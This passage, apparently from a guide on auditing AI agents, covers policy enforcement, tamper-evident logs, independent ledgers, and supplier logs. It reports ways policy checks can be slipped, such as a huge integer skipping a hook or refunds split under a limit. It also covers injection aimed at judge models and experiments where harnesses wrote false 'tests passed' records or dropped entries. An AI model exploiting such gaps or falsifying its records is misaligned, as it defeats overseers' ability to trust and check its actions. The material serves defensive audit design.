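The path from the tool call to the policy engine needs testing too. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, sent 1,360 generated cases and Oathpost's own test cases through four places where the system can intercept a call: inside the agent's program, at an MCP gateway, at a network proxy and in a coding agent's hook (a program that runs before each tool call). Wherever a route could carry a case, the decision and record matched those of the in-program check, with one exception. If an argument contained an integer of 2^53 (about nine quadrillion) or more,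 the hook never consulted the policy engine. In sessions that failed closed, the hook refused the call but left no decision record. In sessions that failed open, an agent could have bypassed the policy by including such a number, and the only trace would have been an increase in a counter of evidence gaps.

Shaw also deliberately made the interception code drop arguments. In 97 of 217 cases, the decision stayed the same, and only comparing the recorded request with the expected one revealed the fault. Tests that check only decisions would have missed these faults, leaving auditors with an incomplete record of what the agent had requested. Shaw built Oathpost and tested no other product, so these results don't show how common such defects are elsewhere.

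### Rules about meaning

The proposition and the refund example both concern "structural policies", which Nian and colleagues define as policies a program can check from fields. Nian and colleagues leave out rules such as "the agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer", and say it is an open problem which of these rules a program could decide.

For some rules that depend on a text's meaning, a structural check is a useful substitute. For example, comparing every postal address in a draft email with the recipient's own record would have stopped the disclosure of the other Ms Berg's address. It wouldn't have stopped a draft that called her home "the flat above the bakery on Mill Street", because no list of fields will cover every way of disclosing personal information.

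Companies can use a second language model to judge such cases, but most designs apply fixed rules first. *AgentTrust* (2026) uses 170 rules and sends ambiguous calls to a model. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a system that draws up a plan from the user's task before the agent starts, checks each call against the plan with ordinary code, and uses a reasoning model only for calls that deviate. This keeps costs down, but a harmful call that the plan allows never reaches the judge.

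Judges can miss harmful actions and block harmless ones. Agent-Sentry, a system covered in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), combines a classifier of action sequences, fixed rules and a model that reviews ambiguous cases. It stopped 94.3% of successful injection attacks in two benchmarks and let 95.1% of harmless runs through. If a company's traffic resembled the benchmarks, the system would stop about 49 of every 1,000 harmless runs. Shaw cites a study in which four of five specialised guard models wrongly flagged harmless actions more often, by 21 to 47 percentage points on one benchmark, when the same action appeared as a shell command instead of a code call. Frontier models used as guards were stable across the two formats.

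A judge also reads the same untrusted text as the agent, so hidden instructions can target both. Shah and Kathrotia describe a middle way in which the model only extracts facts and a fixed rule makes the decision. In the email example, the model might extract that the draft contains one postal address and that the address belongs to customer 33950, and the rule would then block the email. The model may still get a fact wrong, but an auditor can see which one.

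A judge's verdict is opinion evidence, so it belongs in a separate field from the results of mechanical rules. The log should include the judge's model version, prompt and full output, and any score and threshold it uses, because an auditor who reruns the judge later may get a different answer.

### False blocks and harmful sequences

Fixed rules also block legitimate work. Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in its own test collection but also blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). All six were ordinary database queries whose conditions contained "OR", which resembles a common attack. Harmful calls are rare. If one call in 10,000 is harmful, a gateway with that error rate blocks about 120 harmless calls for each harmful one it stops. Reviewers will soon start approving blocked calls out of habit. Teams should measure false blocks on their own traffic and fix the rules responsible, for example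 by adding an exception for one trusted reporting tool, before they ask staff to review more.

Rules that check each call separately also miss harm caused by several calls together. Reading a customer list and emailing a supplier may each be fine, but doing one after the other can leak the list. Under the refund rule, an agent can pay 740 euros as two refunds of 370 without needing approval for either. There is little evidence that current systems catch such sequences. AgentTrust has detectors for seven multi-step attacks, but its benchmarks test only single actions, so they don't measure how much the detectors help.

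*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes rules that take the whole run so far as input. One of them blocks a high-risk agent's external actions until the run contains a human approval. As written, the rule accepts any earlier approval, even one for a different email, so a company adopting it should tie the approval to the specific action.

In August 2026 InfoQ reported that AWS had released Dogwood, an open-source extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to the agent's earlier actions. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* includes a rule that makes each approval valid for only one transfer, which would fix the failed unit test above. Two calls sent at the same moment could presumably both still pass, because the rule counts a transfer only after it has completed. Another example rule adds up the transfers of the last five minutes and blocks any new one that would bring the total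 to 3,000 or more. A similar rule for refunds, with a limit of 500 euros, would catch the two payments of 370.

According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, however, these rules cover only one session and look back at most 24 hours. The caller supplies the session identifier, and a new session starts with an empty history. AWS warns that such a limit is not a security control against a determined caller. An agent can also exceed it unintentionally. If the harness opens a new session for each run and two employees each request a 370-euro refund on the same order, the refunds will together exceed the limit without anyone noticing. A firm limit belongs in the payment system, which can total refunds per order regardless of who or what requested them.

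## Protecting records against alteration and omission

In refund log B, employee e-318 broke the rule by approving their own refund. If someone with write access to the log changed `approver=e-318` to `approver=e-205`, the refund would pass every later check. A company therefore has to protect its records against later changes. It also has to guard against entries that are missing or false from the start. This is harder, and the usual cryptographic techniques do little to help.

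### Append-only storage and hash chains

The simplest protection is storage where entries can be added but not changed or deleted. In a database, an administrator can restrict the logging program to inserting rows. Many cloud storage services offer a lock that blocks deletion until a set date. This protection depends on who controls the settings, because the owner of a database table can usually lift the restriction, edit a row and put the restriction back.

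A hash chain can expose such an edit. A hash, the kind of fingerprint that can tie an approval to an email, takes 32 bytes with the common SHA-256 function, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. In a chain, the hash stored with each entry covers both that entry and the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th entry, H is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. The table shows log B after the edit, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

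| Entry | Text after the edit | Stored hash | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | requested R-882, 740 EUR, requester=e-318 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | approval R-882, 740 EUR, result=yes, approver=**e-205** | 41d9 | e6a2 |
| 3 | paid R-882, 740 EUR | b803 | 05f7 |

Anyone who recomputes the chain finds a mismatch at entry 2. The editor could replace the stored hash 41d9 with e6a2, but then entry 3 wouldn't match. If the editor also replaces b803 with 05f7, the whole chain verifies again. Even for a long log, a program can recompute and replace the hashes in only minutes. The chain is good evidence only if someone the editor can't influence has kept b803, the latest hash (the "head").

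### Signatures, keys and outside timestamps

A digital signature on the log's head makes the log harder to rewrite. The logging system signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A keyed hash takes less computation, but anyone checking it needs the same secret key and could use it to forge entries. It therefore works for checks inside a company but poorly in a dispute with an outsider.

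Signing records takes little time. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed log format, puts it at one to two milliseconds per record, compared with about a tenth of a millisecond for preparing and hashing the record.

Neither the agent nor the people who administer the log should hold the private key. If the harness holds it, an intruder who takes over the harness can sign a rewritten history. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an authorisation system that runs on a separate machine from the agent and leaves no keys on the agent's side. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) points out that NIST's catalogue has a control for this kind of separation, AC-5. In a small company, the log storage and the signing key could both belong to people outside the team that runs the agent, and the finance department or an outside auditor could keep copies of the signed heads.

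Some systems also change the key after every entry, using a one-way function, and delete the old key. An intruder who steals the current key can't work out earlier keys, so they can't forge the entries those keys protected.

A company that holds its own key can sign a new version of last month's log and backdate it. To prevent this, the company can send only the log's head to an outside timestamping authority, which adds the time and signs the result. This proves that the log existed in that form by that time, but not that the times inside it are correct. A company could also timestamp two versions of a log and later produce whichever suits it better, unless an outsider keeps a list of everything it has submitted. Sharif estimates that each request takes roughly 50 to 200 milliseconds, so it makes sense to timestamp entries in batches.

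### Proving one entry without the rest

Suppose an auditor wants to check a single refund in a log of a million events. With a hash chain, the company would have to hand over every record from that refund to the head of the chain. At 512 bytes per record, that could be about 512 megabytes, most of it about other customers.

A Merkle tree avoids this. The logging system hashes every entry, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. Let a, b, c and d be the hashes of four entries:

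root = H( H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d) )

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the company supplies the entry, the hash d and the combined hash H(a ‖ b). The auditor hashes the entry to get c, combines c with the supplied hashes to compute the root, and compares the result with a root that the auditor already trusts. The proof needs one hash per level. A tree for a million events has 20 levels, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, so its proof contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

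A well-designed tree also allows a short proof that entries have only been added to the log. An auditor who kept Monday's root can check on Friday that all of Monday's entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, works this way, and Shaw uses it as the template for checkpoints in Oathpost.

Whichever structure a company chooses, it should hash the personal data and put only the resulting fingerprint in the sealed record. In aiAuthZ, the encrypted text of an old entry can be deleted and the chain still verifies, because the chain covers only a fingerprint of the text. If the sealed entries contained the addresses of both Ms Bergs, deleting one address would break the chain at that point.

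### When the last entries are missing

If someone deletes the last entries of a hash chain, the remaining entries still verify. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI agents that design genomes, explains that every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. If a log contains a request, an approval and a payment, in that order, someone could delete the payment entry and nothing in the chain would reveal it. Signing each entry doesn't expose the deletion, because the signatures on the remaining entries are still valid. Changing the key after every entry doesn't help either, as *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) explains.

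In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited or deleted single entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The log's hash chain detected the change at nine positions but missed it at the last, where no later entry depended on the altered one.

The remedy is to store a checkpoint, made up of the head and the number of entries, where the log's administrators can't change it. If the number in the checkpoint is 10,000 and the log now has 9,990 entries, ten are missing. Entries added since the last checkpoint aren't protected yet, so the interval between checkpoints determines how much someone can delete unnoticed. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which concerns robots controlled by language models, suggests a checkpoint after every privileged action when the risk is high, and at the end of each mission in a low-risk simulator. For a company's agents, a checkpoint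 after each payment and every few minutes otherwise would be a reasonable start.

An ordinary crash can destroy the latest log entries, so an intruder can delete the evidence, crash the machine and make the loss look like an accident. According to the 2019 paper, Blass and Noubir showed that every secure logging system of their day was vulnerable to this attack. A simple defence is to send each entry to another machine as soon as the system writes it.

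### False records with valid seals

All these techniques protect an entry after it is written. A hash chain or signature shows that the record hasn't changed since then, but not that it was originally true or complete.

A hash chain can reveal changes made to a record after it was written, but it can't detect that the record was false or incomplete from the start. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with Aider, an open-source coding agent. They added a hash chain to the record kept by Aider's harness, then made the harness write false records. In 14 runs, the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a paragraph the model had never produced, reporting that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, as it should, since nobody changed the records afterwards. Customers might expect logs sold as "tamper-evident" to detect these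 omissions and fabrications too.

Records can also lose content unintentionally. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. If the model sends more than one, the harness rejects the reply and prompts it for a single call, but the saved record contains neither the reply nor the rejection. With GPT-5.5, the records of 19 out of 28 runs lacked tool calls that the model had made, 37 of 412 calls in total. Most of the missing calls were parallel calls, and 14 contained an argument that the harness rejects.

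The harness refused most of these calls, so their absence from the record usually doesn't hide an action that took place. But as with the missing first draft in the email run, the auditor can't see what the model tried before the version that went through. Dai and colleagues judged that 33 of 365 unaltered records would mislead a reader, and 31 of those came from one product, SWE-agent. Each of those records looked complete and orderly.

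A review of the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenHands and Cline, found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, but the framework wrote it itself. One of these logs had a checksum, which the framework also computed. The other thirteen frameworks kept nothing of the kind.

A language model examined the frameworks and had to cite a file and line for every verdict. A second model, from another company, also found no such record in any of the sixteen frameworks and disagreed on the grade of only one. People didn't check these particular verdicts, and the audit left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code. Nian and colleagues reached a similar result by surveying approaches, only two of which offered tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records.

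### What a careful reader can detect

Dai and colleagues tested whether close reading can reveal a false record, using 140 coding runs in which five harnesses each worked through fourteen tasks twice. Three language models read the records and had to identify the fault in the code. They also read copies of 115 records in which a script had removed, changed or added one item, and had to say whether each copy had been altered. Groups of volunteers did similar work on samples.

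| Reader | Named the fault | Called an altered record altered | Called a clean record altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% of runs | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% of runs | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% of runs | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

The records were clearly useful, since the same models identified the fault in at most 17% of runs when they saw only the final code. But the models were poor at noticing changes to the records. Gemini caught the most, but only because it flagged so many records, including two in five of the unaltered ones. These rates apply to changes made with some care, since the team revised its script over five rounds until a model shown both versions side by side could no longer reliably pick the altered one.

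Omissions seem especially hard to notice. When asked directly whether each Aider record was a faithful account of the run, Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of the 13 faithful ones, a difference too small to be useful. It flagged all 14 records with the invented test report, perhaps because they showed no output from such a test.

The models also overestimated how much of their evidence was corroborated. Each had to quote and label the passages that supported its answer. They labelled 87 to 96% of these passages as corroborated, meaning that they were not just the agent's own words. A mechanical check agreed for only 41 to 69%. If a company has a language model review its agents' logs, the review may therefore sound better supported than it is.

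### Comparing two records of the same run

Dai and colleagues then added an independent record, called a ledger. A separate process logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, every program the harness started and every file that changed. The harness could not write to this ledger. A program then compared the ledger with the harness's own record. Ledger entries missing from the harness's record were omissions, and entries that appeared only in the harness's record were inventions or rewrites.

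For the strictest test, the team fixed all the comparison rules before the runs. The test used three harnesses and a model from a third company. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations: all 19 inventions, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. The search for invented or rewritten text flagged none of the 84 clean records. The search for omissions flagged 15, all from SWE-agent, where tool calls were in fact missing. The team later ran two more harnesses under the same rules. The comparison detected 52 of 56 alterations and found no invented text in the clean records.

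An anchored hash chain would also have exposed these alterations, because a script made them after the runs had ended. But the comparison works regardless of when the false text entered the record. It also detected all 28 records that were already false when Aider wrote them, which the chain missed.

The results depend on good rules. In an earlier test on 115 altered records, the comparison detected 109 of the changes but also flagged 37 unaltered originals under the exemptions set beforehand. Most of these false alarms occurred because the last tool result of a run never goes back to the model, so the log of model traffic doesn't contain it. After the team added more exemptions, one false alarm remained. A company should expect a similar period of adjustment for each harness.

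The method has other weak points:

- **Reused text.** The team asked a model that knew the rules to forge 100 additions. None of the 65 with new wording got through, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence did. A one-line repair stopped every attempt in the second round, though it also flagged 2 of 21 clean Cline records.
- **A harness that deceives the model too.** In one experiment, the harness changed a failed test into a passed one before either the model or the record received it. The false result then appeared in the log of model traffic as well. The test program's exit code, which the ledger recorded separately, exposed the deception in all 11 runs where it occurred.
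- **The final tool result.** The ledger has only the exit code of the program that produced it, so a change to the text can go unnoticed.
- **The operator.** Whoever runs the ledger can rewrite it. The model provider's stored copies matched the ledger exactly for all 708 calls in the strictest test, but in the later runs the provider returned copies of only about three quarters of the calls.

All the tasks were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the experiment provides little evidence about agents that run for days or work mainly in other companies' systems. But the comparison outperformed the best reader by enough that a similar advantage seems likely elsewhere. Giving readers the ledger alongside the record barely changed how often they named the fault. The team didn't ask them to use the ledger to look for alterations, but a program is better suited to that job.

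### Building an independent record

A company doesn't need a research sandbox for this, because the gateways and target systems it already runs can supply much of the second record. For the email agent, the work would be roughly as follows:

1. Close the other routes. The gateway holds the credentials for the model and the tools, and the network blocks direct connections from the harness. In the strictest test by Dai and colleagues, the harness could reach only the logging proxy.
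2. Keep the two records apart. The gateway's log has its own account, storage and administrators, and the harness can't write to it.
3. Put a shared identifier on each action, such as the run identifier or the mail server's message number.
4. Have a program compare the records every day, in both directions, and send unmatched entries to a person.

Suppose the harness logged 310 sent emails in one day and the mail server logged 311 from the account svc-mail. The extra email could be one the agent sent without the harness logging it, or one from the nightly mailing job that shares the account. Comparing the two logs works well only if the agent has its own identity.

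The gateway can also block an action until it has stored the record, as Oathpost does with its decisions. A full disk then stops the agent instead of leaving a gap in the log. This requires a gateway that fails closed, and the company has to accept that a logging fault will interrupt work.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses an invented case to show what a second record adds. A firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the company. For one message, the agent's signed log contains a confirmation from the chat window, and the mail gateway confirms delivery. But the authorisation server, which issues the approvals the policy requires, has no record of one for this email. If that server's log is complete, one such email disproves the claim. To support the claim, the firm would have to match every email in the mail gateway's log to an approval, and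 losing one hour of the server's log could prevent that. A hash chain can't fill such a gap because, as Zhao notes, no field reveals an event that nobody recorded.

### Objections to a second record

When the harness and the gateway each keep a log, somebody who wants to hide an action has to falsify both consistently, and comparing them will usually reveal an accidental gap in either one. That advantage nearly disappears if the same administrator controls both logs. The most serious objection is that the company now has to trust the gateway, which can drop entries if it is faulty or compromised, just as the harness can. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log inside the operator's own systems still requires outsiders to trust the operator. That is acceptable for most internal investigations, but for a dispute with a customer, the company needs a checkpoint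 or a copy that an outsider holds.

A gateway also misses actions that don't pass through it, such as a test that deletes a directory. Dai and colleagues therefore had to log processes and file changes too, and a company would need operating-system capture to do the same. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway in hardware that can prove which software it runs, so that an outsider could check that nobody had switched off the recording. They leave this to future work, and an attacker might still find a route around the hardware.

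The logging proxy added about a millisecond to each model call. The ledger needed at least 1.08 times as much storage as the records it checked. The team's version used 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrote their entire file at every step. The core program was about 230 lines, plus 15 to 26 lines for each record format. These figures suggest that computing costs are minor. Staff time probably costs more, because someone has to update the rules when a harness changes its format and investigate every mismatch. A full second copy of each conversation also gives the company another store of personal data to secure.

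These protections seem justified for agents that can move money, contact outsiders or change production systems. The harness's log and a checkpoint are enough for an agent that drafts internal summaries for a person to edit.

### Anchoring records on a blockchain

A blockchain is another place to keep checkpoints. Agent Flight Recorder, the research prototype that Bindschaedler and colleagues built, groups events into batches and computes a Merkle root Mₜ for each one. It then links that root to the previous batch:

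Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

Only the 32-byte value Rₜ and a pointer to the previous value go onto a public blockchain, while the events stay with the company. Anyone who later receives an event and its Merkle proof can check both against the public value without relying on the company's key or on an intermediary the parties chose beforehand.

Anchoring a log to a blockchain helps most when a company might show different versions of the log to different people, because each version can form a valid hash chain. In the prototype's tests, a hash chain and a Merkle tree detected none of these conflicting versions, while the blockchain anchor detected all of them.

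With 100 events per batch, the paper projects that anchoring would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events on a network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. These figures combine computation measured on a test network with assumed fees and an assumed currency price. At one event per second, up to 100 seconds of activity would be unanchored at any moment.

The evidence for the prototype is limited. Its main tests used synthetic logs, and the real agent records covered only five runs with 38 events in total. The evaluation did not include an experimental comparison with signed checkpoints or a timestamping authority, the obvious alternatives. The system also isn't designed to guarantee that every event reaches the recorder, so an anchored log can be as incomplete as any other. If the company loses the stored events, the public value proves only that a log once existed.

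According to the paper, hash chains and write-once storage are enough for internal audits, and a public log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain for parties that have agreed on an auditor. A blockchain is worth considering mainly when companies whose agents work together can't agree on anyone to hold the checkpoints. A company that buys a product with "blockchain audit trails" for internal use is probably paying for a feature it doesn't need.

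### The draft IETF format

Sharif's log format is an individual Internet-Draft from one author at the company CyberSecAI. Its heading, "Internet Engineering Task Force" (IETF), and the words "Standards Track" could mislead a buyer about its status. Anyone can submit such a draft, and "Standards Track" is only the author's intention. The current version dates from 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027. According to its opening text, it should be cited only as work in progress. A supplier can say that its logs follow the draft, but not that they meet an IETF standard.

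Several of the draft's ideas are sound. Each record has to state whether the system wrote it before, during or after the action. For high-risk AI systems, the format requires one entry before any action that changes something outside the agent, and another with the result. If a payment had an entry before it but none after, an investigator would know to check with the bank. The draft also recommends that, once an agent has a verified identity, a component other than the agent write the records, and that somebody other than the agent's operator run the append-only store.

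Under the draft, a session should end with a closing record that includes a count of the entries, which could reveal that entries are missing from the end. But if someone deletes the last entries along with the closing record, the session looks as if it crashed, and the draft calls for monitoring systems to then add an artificial closing record. The count therefore protects the log only if a copy of the count is stored elsewhere, as the draft recommends for the session's final hash.

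The format also forbids raw inputs and outputs in the record and stores their hashes instead. A company that kept nothing else couldn't find out whose address the email to Ms Berg contained. The draft allows a separate store for the full text, which an investigator would need. The hashes also don't always protect privacy. The draft says nobody can reverse them, but a program can find a short value by trying every possibility. There are only 100,000 five-digit customer numbers, so finding the one behind a plain hash would take less than a second.

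Finally, the draft is unreliable on the law. It places the six-month retention period in Article 12 of the AI Act instead of Articles 19 and 26, and it treats the fields required for remote biometric identification as requirements for every high-risk system. An engineering team can borrow the draft's record structure but should take the legal requirements from the Act.

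## Obtaining suppliers' logs and setting retention and access

The company in the email example runs its own harness, so it decides what to record. When its staff use Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT or Claude, the supplier writes most of the log. The company can then obtain only the records the supplier offers, and only while the supplier keeps them.

### What the suppliers record

Microsoft logs Copilot activity automatically for customers that have auditing turned on. According to Microsoft, the records include the user, the time, the app, and the versions of the agent and model. They also list the files and emails that Copilot accessed, with any sensitivity labels, and can show that a policy blocked access. They include an identifier for each prompt and response but not the text, which staff with the right permissions can view in a separate tool, activity explorer. Entries don't always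 appear immediately, so Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, waited 24 hours before treating an event as missing.

OpenAI gives ChatGPT Enterprise customers compliance logs that do include the text. A December 2025 update to OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024) describes them as immutable files available after a delay of minutes. They cover administrators' changes, sign-ins and the coding agent Codex, among other things. Enkrypt AI, a security vendor whose product reads these logs, also lists Codex's tool calls and the results that connected apps return. The logs' main weakness is their short retention period. Fivetran's *OpenAI Compliance Platform* describes a connector that can fetch only the last 30 days of most of these logs because of a limit on OpenAI's side, and OpenAI's *Governance* gives the same period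 for Codex. If a complaint arrives five weeks after the event, a customer that hasn't exported the logs can no longer retrieve the record.

Anthropic offers three main records. Customers can fetch the first two, the Activity Feed and session transcripts, through the Compliance API. The Activity Feed shows who did what and when, but not the text of prompts or responses. Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ* explains that session transcripts contain prompts, responses and tool calls. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes the third record, a live stream of events from Cowork, an agent for office work. Unlike many agent logs, the stream shows whether the user approved each tool action, rejected it, or had already given permission. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can send a similar stream.

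| Record | Includes text | Delay | Kept for | Notable omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: Copilot audit log | No | Up to about a day | Depends on the licence; Microsoft gives 180 days for other companies' AI apps | Other companies' AI apps, unless the customer pays per record |
| OpenAI: compliance logs | Yes | Minutes | 30 days | Codex used with an API key; software built on OpenAI's API |
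| Anthropic: Activity Feed | No | One minute | Six years | Most events from before the customer turned it on |
| Anthropic: transcripts from users' machines | Yes | Customer retrieves them afterwards | Six years, unless the customer sets another period; 30 days under its healthcare (HIPAA) setting | Claude Code used with an API key or through another cloud company |
| Anthropic: Cowork event stream | Only if the customer turns it on | Real time | As long as the customer chooses | Text from sessions started on the web or a phone |

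The same tool can leave a full record or almost none, depending on how the employee signs in. Anthropic keeps a transcript when an engineer uses Claude Code with the company's enterprise account, but the Compliance API has no transcript of the session if the engineer uses an API key instead. Codex has the same gap. A company that relies on these logs should block the sign-in methods that bypass them, or capture those sessions itself.

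Even a full transcript lacks several fields that an investigator needs. Anthropic's transcripts omit tool definitions, MCP server configuration and, for sessions on users' machines, the system prompt (the standing instructions). Anthropic also warns that a local transcript covers only the requests to Claude and Claude's responses, so it can miss events on the device, such as a test script deleting a directory.

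Google sells its own Gemini models and also hosts Claude. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that Google is the data processor for the Claude service it manages, and that Google's retention terms apply. Two departments using the same Claude model may therefore have to ask different companies for the records. A buyer of Gemini needs the same details from Google as from the other suppliers, separately for the office products and the cloud platform.

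### Hidden reasoning and zero data retention

Many current models generate reasoning text before they answer. Anthropic leaves this text out of every session transcript, and suppliers' APIs often return only a summary. A company that logs reasoning should label each entry as full text or summary, so that nobody quotes a summary as the original. Tool calls and their results usually show what the agent did even without the reasoning text, which makes its omission less serious.

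Losing the prompts and responses is more serious, but some customers pay a supplier to discard them. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the supplier agrees not to store prompts and responses after it has answered. The data can then leak from one fewer place, but the customer also loses a possible independent record. Dai and colleagues checked their ledger against the model provider's stored copies, which they could not have done under ZDR.

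OpenAI normally keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may contain prompts and responses. Zero data retention (ZDR) keeps customer content out of them. It also overrides the `store` setting, so a harness can't save a response on OpenAI's servers and fetch it later. Anthropic's Compliance API doesn't capture sessions that run on users' machines under ZDR. In both cases, the customer's own log becomes the only full copy.

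ZDR also has exceptions. Anthropic may keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its safety systems flag a session. Batch jobs and uploaded files fall outside the arrangement at both companies because these features need storage. IntuitionLabs' *Zero Data Retention in AI* calls ZDR a spectrum of arrangements, so a contract should name the models and features covered.

In June 2026 Anthropic introduced 30-day retention for its newest models, on the grounds that serious misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts. After customers objected, it announced a replacement on 1 September, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that can keep monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. OpenAI's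 *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a similar design two weeks earlier.

The suppliers designed the conversation stores in customers' own accounts to detect misuse, and Anthropic analyses only a rolling window of traffic, so these stores may not work as audit logs. Before a company counts one as evidence, it should check that its investigators can read and search it and that it keeps old entries.

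### The missing entries in Copilot's audit log

In July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, was testing a new feature against Microsoft's audit log when he noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarised a file without leaving the expected entry for that file. Korman recounts in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that a user could also cause the omission on purpose. An employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential documents through Copilot without leaving the usual record.

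Korman reported the fault immediately. Microsoft rated it "important" and said a full fix would be out on 17 August. It didn't issue a CVE, the public identifier that security teams use to track vulnerabilities, because it reserved those for cloud faults rated "critical". On 14 August it told Korman it didn't plan to inform customers. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that Michael Bargury, the founder of another company, had pointed out the problem at a security conference a year earlier. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports that its own test after the fix found the files listed in the record.

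The fault left information out of the logs, and nobody reported false entries, so heise online's headline that Copilot falsified access logs goes too far. Korman's conclusion that any organisation with Copilot licences "probably" has a wrong log is hard to check, because neither Korman nor Microsoft published how often the fault occurred by chance, and customers can't count their own missing entries. For dates before 18 August 2025, the lack of a Copilot entry for a file is weak evidence that nobody read it through Copilot.

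When Copilot reads a file for a user, Microsoft logs a Copilot interaction rather than an ordinary file access. Korman considers this correct because the user didn't open the file directly. However, if the Copilot entry is faulty, there is no ordinary access entry to compare it with.

Knowles found a similar fault in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Four kinds of administrative change produced no log entries, although Microsoft documented them as logged. They included removing an agent's sign-in requirement and turning off its conversation logging. Microsoft fixed all four by October 2025, but in November entries for two of them were missing again. In March 2026 its engineers told Knowles that they couldn't reproduce the problem. Knowles works for Datadog, which sells log monitoring, but the article includes a dated list of the exchanges with Microsoft. One successful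 test evidently doesn't guarantee that a supplier's log will stay complete.

### Questions for the purchase contract

These cases suggest what a customer should ask before it signs:

1. Which products, sign-in methods and hosting routes create a record, and which don't?
2. Does the record contain the text of prompts, responses, tool arguments and tool results, and where does the supplier cut long texts? Anthropic cuts each tool input and each text result at 10,000 bytes unless the customer requests more.
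3. When does recording start, and who can turn it off? Anthropic advises customers to set it up before staff get access, because nobody can fill the gap later.
4. How long can an event take to appear in the log, and does the supplier guarantee that limit?
5. How long does the supplier keep each type of record, and what can shorten that period?
6. How can the customer tell that an export is complete? Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* explains that its lists come without a total count or checksum, so the customer has to log the start point, end point and number of records itself.
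7. Will the supplier report faults in the log, with the dates and types of event affected?
8. Which of the supplier's employees can read the customer's content, and can the customer see when they do? Anthropic has an event type for such access.
9. Will the supplier preserve records on request, and how long can the customer export them after the contract ends?

A small customer probably can't change a large supplier's terms, but it can use the supplier's answers to work out what it has to record itself. A customer with some bargaining power should press hardest for notice of logging faults, because it can test most of the supplier's other answers but can't easily discover that a past log was incomplete.

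### Personal data and secrets in the company's own log

The full log of the email run contains two customers' records, including a home address the agent should never have disclosed. Other runs may contain passwords from a configuration file, unpublished financial results or an employee's question about an illness. Under the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, a company may keep only the personal data its purpose requires. An investigator, however, would prefer to keep everything, because nobody knows in advance which detail will matter.

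Security is a reason for restraint too. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* argues that if a general audit log contained prompts, an intruder with one administrator's account could harvest large amounts of company data from it. Four measures reduce these risks at different costs to the evidence:

| Measure | Benefit | Cost to an investigation |
|---|---|---|
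| Redaction before storage | The sensitive text never enters the log | The text is gone for good, and the program may also remove harmless details |
| Separate encrypted store | The text survives, with its own access rules and deletion date | Nobody can read it if the company loses the key |
| Hash in place of the text | Anyone with a copy of the text can check that it matches | Without a surviving copy, the hash shows very little |
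| Role-based access | The record stays complete, and fewer people can read it | Some delay; it doesn't reduce what the company holds |

Companies should remove passwords and access keys before storing a log. These have almost no value as evidence, and a key's identifier is enough to show which key an agent used. Personal data is harder to remove without losing evidence. If a program had replaced every address in the email run with "[ADDRESS]", the company could see that the message contained an address but not whose it was. Consistent labels work better. If the customer record and the email both contain "[ADDRESS-33950]", an investigator can trace the disclosure without seeing the address itself. Redaction programs miss some sensitive data, particularly in free text, so a redacted log still needs protection.

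A hash is enough for the sent email because the mail server keeps a copy, but not for the customer lookup, because someone may later correct the record and overwrite the old version. Hashes of short values such as customer numbers also need a secret key, because plain ones are easy to reverse.

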